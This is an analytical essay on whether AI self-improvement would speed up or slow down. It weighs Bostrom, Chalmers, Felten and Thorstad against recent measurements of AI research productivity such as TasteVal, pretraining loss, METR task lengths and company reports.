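How long each round of improvement takes can matter as much as how large the gain is. Fermi's reactor multiplied its neutrons by 1.0006 per generation and doubled its output every two minutes, because some neutrons emerged only after a delay. With the same multiplication but no delay, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky expects an AI to look for fast rounds, such as rewriting its own code, and to avoid slow ones, such as waiting for a chip factory. In a footnote he compares an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 0.1 per cent in an hour. The second, reinvested every hour, grows about 6,300-fold in a year.

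### Recalcitrance

Bostrom's formula, which divides the effort spent on improving a system by its recalcitrance, fits the same model. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of ability, which is *m* × *I*^(*m* − 1) in the model. It is constant when *m* = 1, rises with ability when *m* is above 1, and falls when *m* is below 1.

Constant recalcitrance gives only exponential growth. Bostrom gets faster growth by supposing that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, so that every doubling of ability takes the same effort. Once AI supplies nearly all the effort, each doubling takes half as long as the last. With his figures, ability doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Yudkowsky used the same pattern in a 1996 essay quoted by Chalmers, in which computing speed doubles after two years of work by AI, then after one year, then six months,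 then three. Yudkowsky no longer endorses the date he derived from it.

According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, his reasons why recalcitrance should fall include that a project could suddenly buy far more hardware, and that an AI which has just learned to read well could absorb the internet. The summary's writer doubts that such easy gains would remain, because builders who could improve a weaker system by buying chips or feeding it more text would have done so long before it reached the human level. Language models have borne this out, since they are already trained on a large share of everything people have written.

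The same summary illustrates how weak the feedback is until AI does nearly all the work. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working time on searches. The company saves 0.05 per cent of its time, so its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which most of a system's improvement comes from its own work. The model assumes that AI has passed the crossover, and the doubling times apply only after that.

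It also assumes that more effort brings more progress, but this is not always visible in practice. Public spending on renewable energy research rose steeply around 1980, after an oil crisis. *Superintelligence 6* found "surprisingly little relationship" between this spending and progress in the technologies, some of which improved along an almost straight line. Effort added quickly may produce less progress than effort the field has had time to absorb.

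### What the proportionality thesis leaves out

Chalmers's proportionality thesis is that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems, but it does not specify how long each generation takes. If each generation of AI can design a successor 10 per cent better than itself, a hundredfold rise in ability takes 49 generations, and Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only that far. In the model, those 49 generations take 9 years with *m* = 0.5, 46 years with *m* = 1 and 1,980 years with *m* = 2, and the thesis holds in all three cases. Chalmers addresses speed with a separate assumption, that AI will run on hardware much faster than a brain.

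The thesis can also fail outright, as in his series of gains of 10, 5, 2.5 per cent and so on, which total about 21 per cent. Walsh gives a similar series, in which each change is half the size of the last and total intelligence never more than doubles. This limits progress much more than a large *m* does. However steep the curve *R* = *I*^*m* is, ability on it keeps rising without limit, whereas gains that halve each time add up to a ceiling. Even if each gain is only a tenth smaller than the last (10, 9, 8.1 per cent), ability never exceeds about 2.65 times the starting level. Walsh cites the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who proposed a "complexity brake", meaning that the problems AI has to solve to become more intelligent may get harder faster than AI gets better.

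The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that the gains could shrink, and Chalmers answered that his argument had already excluded this by requiring each system to be better than the last by at least a fixed amount. That keeps the argument valid, but its conclusion then depends on whether such systems will exist. Chalmers acknowledges that he has no conclusive argument for the thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his paper focused on it.

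He also repeats a parody of Good's argument that he heard from a teacher in one of his audiences. A superteacher could teach other people to be even better teachers, who could do the same, so there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects one, presumably because a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not make pupils 10 per cent better at teaching, and because the pupils' brains set a limit. Machine design may differ in both respects, but that needs separate evidence, because Good's argument has the same form as the parody.

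### Barely faster than a straight line

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, made the best-known case for very weak returns on the university's CITP blog. Chess programs' ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years while computing power and the efficiency of algorithms grew exponentially. If designing machines follows the same pattern, he writes, then intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. An AI a million times as intelligent as some baseline would improve only six times as fast as one ten times as intelligent as that baseline. Over a period *T*, intelligence would grow roughly as *T* × log *T*, which is only slightly faster than a straight line and close to the case of *m* = 2.

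Felten finds it very plausible, based on his knowledge of the theory of computation, that machine design is like chess, but he does not claim to know this. He also says exponential growth would not necessarily feel like an explosion. A savings account that pays 1 per cent interest grows exponentially. Computing power grew about ten-billion-fold over several decades, and he thinks it changed society only gradually.

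The weakness in the argument is the rating scale. Every 400 Elo points multiply a player's odds by ten, so odds grow exponentially when ratings grow linearly. If research output behaved like odds, the 242 points that Thompson and colleagues found for each tenfold increase in computing power would multiply output by four, and *m* would be about 1.65. Doublings would still get slower, but far less than Felten suggests. Nobody knows whether research output behaves more like ratings or odds, and computing power is only part of research effort. Chess is therefore a reason to take slow growth seriously, but it does not establish a value for *m*.

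### Thorstad's five reasons

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes the fullest case against acceleration in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he gives five reasons to doubt that AI's intelligence would grow at an accelerating rate.

He starts by arguing that the claim is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. The growth would have to continue until machines were hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people, and even exponential growth at 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to produce a thousandfold increase. Rapid growth also tends to end. A 1960 model of world population, which fitted the trend at the time, predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026. This is a good reason not to extend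 a curve through many doublings merely because it fits the first few, but it is a weaker objection to a forecast of three or four doublings.

Thorstad next compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. People catch the slow fish in the shallows first, and later catches take longer. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. His most relevant example is computer chips. From 1971 to 2014, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but according to the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, the research effort needed for each doubling rose eighteen-fold.

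He adds that fishing out is a property of the pond, so AI researchers would face it too. That seems right, and it fits the model, in which *m* is the same whoever does the research. But the eighteen-fold rise does not show that progress would slow if chips did the research on chips. The rise was spread over about 21.5 doublings, so each doubling needed only 14 per cent more effort than the last. In the model, that is an *m* of about 0.19, far below 1. Chips were improving much faster than ideas were getting harder to find.

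The same confusion arises with broader statistics. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites an estimate by the same economists that research productivity across the whole economy halves about every 13 years, and treats this as bad news for anyone who expects AI to transform the economy. At that rate, productivity would fall about tenfold in 43 years. Productivity in chip research fell by more than that over 43 years, yet chips improved about three-million-fold. We can infer little about acceleration from a yearly rate of decline unless we also know how much the technology improved each year.

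Bottlenecks are another of Thorstad's reasons. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the remaining tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. *Why AI may not foom* makes the same point with the example of a programmer who spends 5 per cent of the working day looking through code. A perfect tool for this would save only that 5 per cent.

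This objection is more serious than the pond. In the fastest case in the first table, *m* = 0.5, if a tenth of the work of research, such as waiting for experiments, always takes as long as it did at the human level, the doublings take 3.1, 2.4, 2.1, 2.1, 2.3, 2.8 and 3.6 years. Progress speeds up until AI has about 16 times its starting ability, then slows, even though the difficulty curve has no upturn. An AI might find ways around the slow tenth, for instance by running smaller experiments, but it would have to keep finding new ones.

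Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. These limits will slow growth eventually, but not necessarily soon.

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. He cites research by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only steady gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. He invites anyone who prefers a different measure to propose one that shows exponential gains.

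Given the chip figures, if AI did the research on chips, each doubling of chip capacity would have to raise the AI's research output by at least 14 per cent to keep the next doubling from taking longer. If the gains were only linear, with each doubling adding half of the starting output (1, 1.5, 2, 2.5), the doublings would get shorter for about five rounds and then lengthen. From the eighteenth onwards they would take longer than the first, but by then chips would have improved more than 100,000-fold. Thorstad is right that linear gains cannot sustain acceleration for ever, but they could sustain it for quite a while.

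### His objections to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with one example. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, but Turing's designs led to the computer and an average person's lead to nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single point on the curve, from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. One point is not enough to estimate the model's exponent. Thorstad also points out that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still could not have designed a computer, so the example is about design ability, not intelligence. It isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small. These objections seem to defeat the example, but the thesis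 could still be true.

Thorstad thinks Bostrom's arguments fail in two ways. Some describe plausible improvements, such as simplifying an emulated brain, training on more data or buying more hardware, but give no reason to think these would continue long enough to produce superintelligence. For example, an AI that had read the whole Library of Congress would know what humanity already collectively knows, and that knowledge "has only taken us so far". Others, such as the suggestion that one clever insight might be all that is missing, restate the conclusion without supporting it.

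Thorstad considers Bostrom's appeal to history factually wrong. To justify recalcitrance that falls as 1/*I*, Bostrom supposes that systems have doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, in line with the record of chips and software. Thorstad answers that the effort for chips rose eighteen-fold, and concludes that recalcitrance was increasing. This seems to be a mistake. He defines recalcitrance as the effort needed for one more *unit*, and a doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as a doubling in 1971. So although the effort per doubling rose eighteen-fold, the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of roughly 160,000. Bostrom's assumption is too optimistic, but for hardware it is closer to the record than Thorstad's correction. A separate objection still holds, that more transistors do not mean proportionately more intelligence.

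### Replies, and the trouble with copies

Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson answered Thorstad and other sceptics in a paper announced in a 2025 forum post, *rebooting the singularity*. They separate a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has much better arguments behind it and faces weaker objections. They also defend the strong version, using evidence about progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur. The abstract of *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar middle position, that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but it is credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI can do in ways that matter for safety.

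This retreat is sensible because Thorstad's reasons mostly concern how long acceleration could last. In the example with the bottleneck, progress speeds up only temporarily, but AI still passes a hundred times its starting ability within 19 years.

The discussion under the post turned to whether doubling computing power doubles research output. One of the paper's authors imagines a machine that duplicates a talented researcher. The copies start with the same ideas and training, but they can retrain and have new ideas, as engineers do. A company that keeps hiring, by contrast, has to settle for weaker and weaker candidates. The author concludes that research output grows roughly in proportion to the number of copies.

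A commenter agreed about the first few copies but said a whole company of them would be "a literal groupthink factory" with Ava's blind spots built in. The author had also argued that copies would work on many tasks in parallel rather than try to do one task more accurately. The commenter replied that quality seems to matter more than quantity here, and asked whether five instances of ChatGPT would come up with research ideas five times as good. The author's point is fair because many open problems can be worked on in parallel, but it is weaker for a problem that needs one good idea.

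We can include this disagreement in the model by assuming that doubling the number of copies multiplies research output by 2^*λ*, where *λ* is 1 if copies never get in each other's way. Each doubling of ability then takes 2^(*m* − *λ*) times as long as the last, so progress speeds up only if *m* is below *λ*. If doubling the copies produced only 41 per cent more research, *λ* would be 0.5. Progress would then slow down if *m* were 0.8, but would still speed up if *m* were 0.19, the figure for chips.

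### Who has to prove what

Felten and Thorstad both place the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion. They are right when the prediction is that doublings will keep getting shorter through ten or twenty rounds. Anyone who predicts this has to show that *m* stays below *λ* over that whole range and that no step of the research stays slow. Chalmers's example and Bostrom's scenarios don't show this, and the lack of an upturn at the human level doesn't help to show it.

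But the prediction that progress will slow down once AI takes over the research also needs support. Chalmers asks opponents to say whether they think the argument fails because intelligence has a limit, because returns diminish, or because people or machines choose not to go on. It isn't enough to say that ideas are getting harder to find, because they also got harder to find in chips, where returns were more than high enough for acceleration. The sceptic has to show that difficulty rises faster than research output, or identify the part of the work that will stay slow.

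Steady exponential growth is not a safe default either, because in the model it requires *m* to equal *λ* exactly, and there is no reason to expect that. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for a long time, and the view that Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson extends this pattern to AI at a faster rate. But the number of researchers has grown too, so we can't tell from this record what happens when the researchers are themselves the AI systems being improved.

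Anyone who claims only that a few quick doublings are likely needs *m* to be below *λ* for only a short stretch just past the human level. We can estimate whether this holds by looking at how much extra research each recent doubling of AI's efficiency has taken.

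## What do measurements of AI research show so far?

Researchers have estimated *r*, the returns to research, from records of how much research went into each recent doubling of AI's efficiency. Since late 2025, they have also been able to compare AI directly with professional AI researchers. In this section, the human level means the ability of those professionals at their own work.

Most published graphs show progress per year, but the difficulty curve is about progress per unit of effort. Because spending on AI has risen so fast, the two can look very different, as with chess programs.

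### Estimating r from the past

Estimating *r* requires records of software efficiency and research effort. Software efficiency is how little computing power a model needs to reach a fixed score, and research effort is usually measured by the number of researchers or the money spent on them. If both have grown exponentially for a long time, *r* is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles in a year divided by the number of times effort doubles. For example, if efficiency triples every year (1.58 doublings) and effort doubles, *r* is about 1.6.

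| Yearly growth in efficiency | Effort grows 1.5-fold | Effort doubles | Effort triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 3-fold | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 5-fold | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

None of these growth rates would be very surprising for recent years, and *r* = 1 separates progress that speeds up from progress that slows down. So modest disagreements about the inputs can reverse the answer.

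Published estimates vary about as widely as the figures in the table. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, applied a more careful version of this method to several kinds of software. It got about 0.8 for chess engines and above 1 for computer vision and some other fields. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden let *r* range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. They estimate a roughly 60 per cent chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of progress into one. That forecast depends on the wide range for *r*, so it is uncertain too.

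In 2026, the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much more research AI must do for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) if progress is to sustain itself. The index combines the scores of many tests into a single number. OpenAI's o3 scored 147 in April 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March 2026, according to Epoch AI. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) summarise the estimate in *TasteVal*, a test of how well AI plans experiments. Research effort has to rise by more than about 17 per cent per point, but the speed-ups that companies had reported implied only about 9 per cent, a little over half of the feedback needed.

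But Cunningham and colleagues counted only the extra research work that a better AI gets out of each unit of computing power it thinks with. They left out its ability to choose better experiments.

### Can thought replace chips?

AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. A million AI systems doing research with the chips of one small laboratory would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. This compute objection is the most specific version of Thorstad's point about bottlenecks, and its strength depends on how easily extra thought can replace extra experiments.

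Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, thought and chips work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The higher σ is, the more easily one replaces the other. The table shows how research output changes if the amount of thought rises a thousandfold and the number of chips stays the same, assuming the two mattered equally at the start.

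| σ | Research output |
|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 2.58 | 330 times |

At 0.5, output never passes twice its starting level however much thought there is.

The top and bottom rows roughly match two estimates from the same data. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimated σ from the staff numbers and computing power of four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model gave a σ of 2.58. When they accounted for useful experiments getting bigger as the best models get bigger, σ came out at about zero. The whole dispute is about which of these two models is right, and ten years of data from four companies are not enough to tell.

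The same record can also support opposite conclusions about AI replacing researchers, depending on how much of the work is credited to chips. Suppose that efficiency has tripled every year while the number of researchers grew 1.5-fold and computing power fourfold. Counting only researchers gives an *r* of 2.7, and AI that replaced them would speed progress up a great deal. If chips did half of the work, effort grew by 1.29 doublings a year and *r* is 1.2. Doubling the researchers then raises output by only 41 per cent, as in the case where copies get in each other's way. Progress would slow down after AI replaced them.

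Tom Davidson of Forethought has replied that researchers short of chips would change how they work. They could run smaller experiments, stop hopeless ones sooner, and think longer about each result. More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. These are reasonable answers, but until 2026 nobody had measured how many chips better choices could replace.

### Planning experiments against experts

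Jaffe and Sherburn's test measures skill at designing experiments and interpreting results, separately from programming skill. They wrote eight open-ended problems, such as choosing the text to train a small language model on, and gave each one to a "Researcher", either an AI model or a person, who could only describe experiments and interpret the results. A separate AI agent, the same for every Researcher, wrote the code and ran the experiments on a single chip, for at most 40 hours of chip time.

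The score is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a result and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two of them attempted each problem without AI help, and the best attempt served as the standard.

GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 4.8 had 0.84, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed the experts with 2.30 (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a person. The multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, then every three months (range 1.7 to 5 months). These results show no apparent obstacle at the experts' level.

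However, the measurements extend only a short way past the experts. A multiplier of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings above their level, or less than four months of progress at the recent pace. The best of two or three people on each problem is also a lower standard than the best person in the field.

The same runs show no acceleration if one ignores chip time and compares only the final results. By that measure, the models' scores relative to the experts have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Both findings can be true because results improve more and more slowly towards the end of a run. A model that finishes slightly ahead of an expert may have matched that expert many hours earlier, so a small gain in the final result appears as a large saving in chip time. The saving matters to a company short of chips, while the final result matters to a company looking for a better method than anyone has found.

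Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas. None of the 540 final submissions by AI models contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The human submissions contained none either, though 72 per cent of them combined known methods and 8 per cent changed one substantially. So the experts were not inventing much in 40 hours of chip time. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four problems, as it usually is in real research, the multiplier of both models tested fell by about half. That is more worrying for anyone extrapolating, although with only four problems the drop could be chance.

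If the recent trend continues and holds for research at the largest scale, each extra ECI point makes experiments about 16 per cent more productive. Jaffe and Sherburn put this figure into Cunningham and colleagues' model and find that progress could sustain itself over most of the plausible range if AI directs all the experiments. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only in the more optimistic half of the range, and nowhere in it once experiments take more than about 30 per cent of the budget. In another forecasting model, the same figure raises from 51 to 88 per cent the chance that better experimental judgement alone produces runaway gains. Jaffe and Sherburn call both results naive extrapolations. The research problems measured so far all fit on one chip and give quick, clean feedback, the conditions in which training by reward works best.

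TasteVal measures progress per unit of experimental effort. It does not include the money and research that went into building each successive model, so it does not show whether the models themselves have become harder to improve.

### Pretraining loss

One measurement does come from pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict text. Companies spend much of their computing power on this stage. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text it has not seen. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text, engineers take the probability the model gave it, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37 per cent, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47 per cent.

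OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) reports the loss of 13 models on the company's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. For METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these points in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

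Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead. Under these laws, the part of the loss above some floor shrinks by a fixed proportion each time effective computing power grows by a fixed factor. Effective computing power is the product of chips and software efficiency. Suppose the floor is 0.6 and the part above it shrinks in proportion to effective computing power raised to the power −0.1. Going from 0.9 to 0.8 would then take 58 times as much effective computing power, and going from 0.8 to 0.7 would take another 1,024 times as much. Nobody knows the real floor, as OpenAI admits, but equal steps in loss should get harder. A faster fall therefore means that effective computing power grew very quickly or that researchers found a better way to use it.

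The factor of seven comes from comparing recent progress with the slow period before it. GPT-4 had a loss of 0.91 in March 2023, and o3 had 0.902 two years later. From GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by about 0.06 a year, and the recent pace is two to three times that. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that after struggling for two years to scale up its pretraining, OpenAI solved the problem, and two years of ordinary research and a large stock of unused chips then produced gains at the same time. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and in smaller part to automation. It also says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

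Part of the shape may come from how the loss was measured. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the average loss per token depends on where the splits fall. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

OpenAI's models improved quickly in 2025 while its loss curve was flat, so an apparent sharp rise in difficulty on one measure can be misleading. Anthropic replied to OpenAI in December with its own curve, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss leaves out the second stage of training, where models learn by reward. According to a Chinese news report on this reply, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, GPT-4o and o1 had losses of about 0.904 and o3 had 0.902, but they scored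 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than any of them, 0.876, but scored only 137. Lowering the loss had become harder, but the companies were improving their models through learning by reward.

OpenAI did not say how much computing power each model used, so outsiders can't convert its curve into progress per unit of effort. Kaplan discloses that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many used far fewer. That suggests much of Anthropic's progress came from better software, but plotting a curve would require the figure for every model.

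### Task lengths and puzzles

METR's best-known measure is the length of task an AI can complete. METR times skilled people on software tasks, has the AI attempt the same tasks, and finds the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. A "two-hour" model succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may finish them much faster. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

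Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives later task lengths of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The length doubled about every five months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and about every three months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6. This apparent acceleration is uncertain because METR's range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. At 5 hours, the last doubling time would be about eight months, slower than the old trend, and at 66 hours it would be about six weeks.

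The newest models are hard to measure because they solve nearly all of the longest tasks. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and the last model on its list of updates is an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from May 2026. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

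Progress on puzzles has been even faster. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive games that players must work out without instructions. When ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored below 1 per cent. In November, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent in a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent in the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent in the standard set-up. On the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's best model went from 3 per cent to 95.8 per cent in about eighteen months. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models cannot handle anything new. They give little information about progress beyond the human level because, as with ImageNet, scores cannot rise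 once the test is solved.

### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Infobae reported in October that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

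The share of work that AI does differs from the speed-up it provides. If AI did 26 per cent of a fixed amount of work instantly and didn't help with the rest, the work would be finished 1.35 times as fast. The amount of code produced is an even less direct measure of research. According to one of METR's *Notes*, maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a standard programming test. In another, from July, Thomas Kwa argues that the researchers' productivity had plausibly more than doubled when they were reported to be producing eight times as much code.

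METR then investigated using Anthropic's internal scores, records of computing power and about 15 interviews. In return for this access, Anthropic could redact anything from the published report. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main findings. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that a faster increase in training compute had not caused this, and thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of it. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) puts that contribution at about 80 per cent. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but said that it was not confident and that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times. The public cannot check these conclusions because the published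 report omits most of the evidence METR found informative.

This is the best evidence so far that AI has sped up its own development, but there are other ways to read the same scores. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, notes that progress in OpenAI's models also sped up about twofold in 2024, when they began to learn reasoning through reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic's models showed no such change then. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-time benefit a year later. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph as a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one.

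The interviews and surveys are evidence against a purely delayed benefit, since Anthropic's staff described large help from AI. But a year at twice the old pace would not show that progress sustains itself, because self-sustaining progress would have to keep pulling further ahead of the old pace. Suppose research effort has been doubling every two years, and AI agents suddenly double it on top of that, after which it grows at the old rate. Progress runs at twice its former pace at first, 1.55 times after one year, 1.33 after two and 1.14 after four. The pace falls back whatever *r* is, because the new effort adds to an ever larger total of past effort.

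The speed-up also does not show that progress has become easier. If AI doubled research effort and progress went 1.9 times as fast, each unit of effort achieved slightly less than before.

### What Google reports

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and more investment in the organisation.

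These results fit the compute objection well. If experiments limit progress, making code easier to write should help little, and adding chips should help a lot. The results also imply that returns to effort were falling, because, as in computer chess, steady progress took more and more computing power, in addition to whatever the AI contributed.

In an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in recent gains. This may be a reversal, since models improved a good deal that autumn. But the two statements can both be true, because if each gain is getting harder, AI's help may be what keeps the rate of progress steady. Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement to counter the October report, so the report deserves more weight.

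Epoch AI found something similar in its public data. On three of its four measures, ability began rising faster at about the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, based on WeirdML, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed steady progress throughout. Companies had not been training their models for those conditions, so part of the acceleration may come from training aimed at what the other tests measure.

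### The case for a long wait

Ege Erdil, who worked on Epoch AI's estimates of *r*, expects full automation of work to take much longer than the recent graphs suggest. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and gave 2040 as the median date for full automation.

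In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil argued that deep learning gained its major new abilities while computing power grew by many factors of ten, and that AI still lacked several abilities an independent worker needs, such as staying on course through a long project. Erdil also argued that better algorithms depended on the same growth, because researchers needed larger machines to find them, and that companies cannot keep multiplying their spending for much longer.

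In Erdil's account, progress can slow without a sharp upturn in difficulty at any point. Suppose that every tenfold increase in computing power produces the same gain. If computing power grows fivefold a year, a gain arrives every 1.4 years. If money runs short and growth falls to 1.5-fold a year, the next gain takes 5.7 years. Someone tracking only the dates of the gains would think AI had stalled, although the difficulty curve had not changed.

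The results at Google and gw's explanation of the loss curve support Erdil's view. METR's finding that Anthropic sped up without its training compute growing faster is evidence against it. The models' multipliers in TasteVal probably are too, because getting twice as much out of each chip has the same effect as having more chips. Models have also gained some of the missing abilities since 2025. It is still unclear how much of the work of AI research resembles the tests.

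Several results suggest that test tasks resemble real work less than one would hope. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch's standard for employees. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data OpenAI and Google have released on their internal AI use. The length of real tasks that AI could handle at OpenAI with 80 per cent reliability grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or the AI forecasts would predict. METR agrees that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. If the gap between test results and real work keeps widening, graphs of test scores overstate how much research effort AI adds.

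METR's newest measure, the expenditure horizon, compares the progress that AI agents and people make per dollar. It is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement; below it, the agent achieves more for the same money (METR, 2026). The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR roughly estimates that each further 1 per cent cost people about $2,500, mostly spent on ideas that failed. Six AI models, given up to $10,000 each, had horizons between $0 and $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, improved the record by about 1 and 1.5 per cent respectively.

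In July 2026, then, it was still cheaper to use people than models for any sizeable improvement on that problem. Three months later, Opus 5.5 planned experiments better than experts did, at a thirtieth of the cost. The model was newer, but the task was also different. The contest starts from a design that volunteers had already improved 77 times, so the easy ideas are gone, while everyone in TasteVal starts near the beginning. Frontier research is probably more like the contest.

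### Which measurements could show an upturn?

A measure can reveal a sharp rise in difficulty just past expert level only if it can register performance above that level and the effort behind each gain is known. Most current measures fail at least one of these conditions.

| Measure | Where it stops | Is the effort known? | Could it show an upturn past experts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100 per cent | no | no |
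| Share of research that AI leads | 100 per cent | no | no |
| METR task length | about 16 hours for now | no | only with longer tasks |
| Pretraining loss | an unknown floor | not published per model | only with training compute and the floor |
| ECI | no fixed top, but its tests fill up | no | a slowdown, but not its cause |
| Expenditure horizon | no top | yes, for each attempt | a gap in what each dollar buys |
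| TasteVal | far above the experts | chip time per run, but not the cost of building the model | yes, if repeated with that cost |

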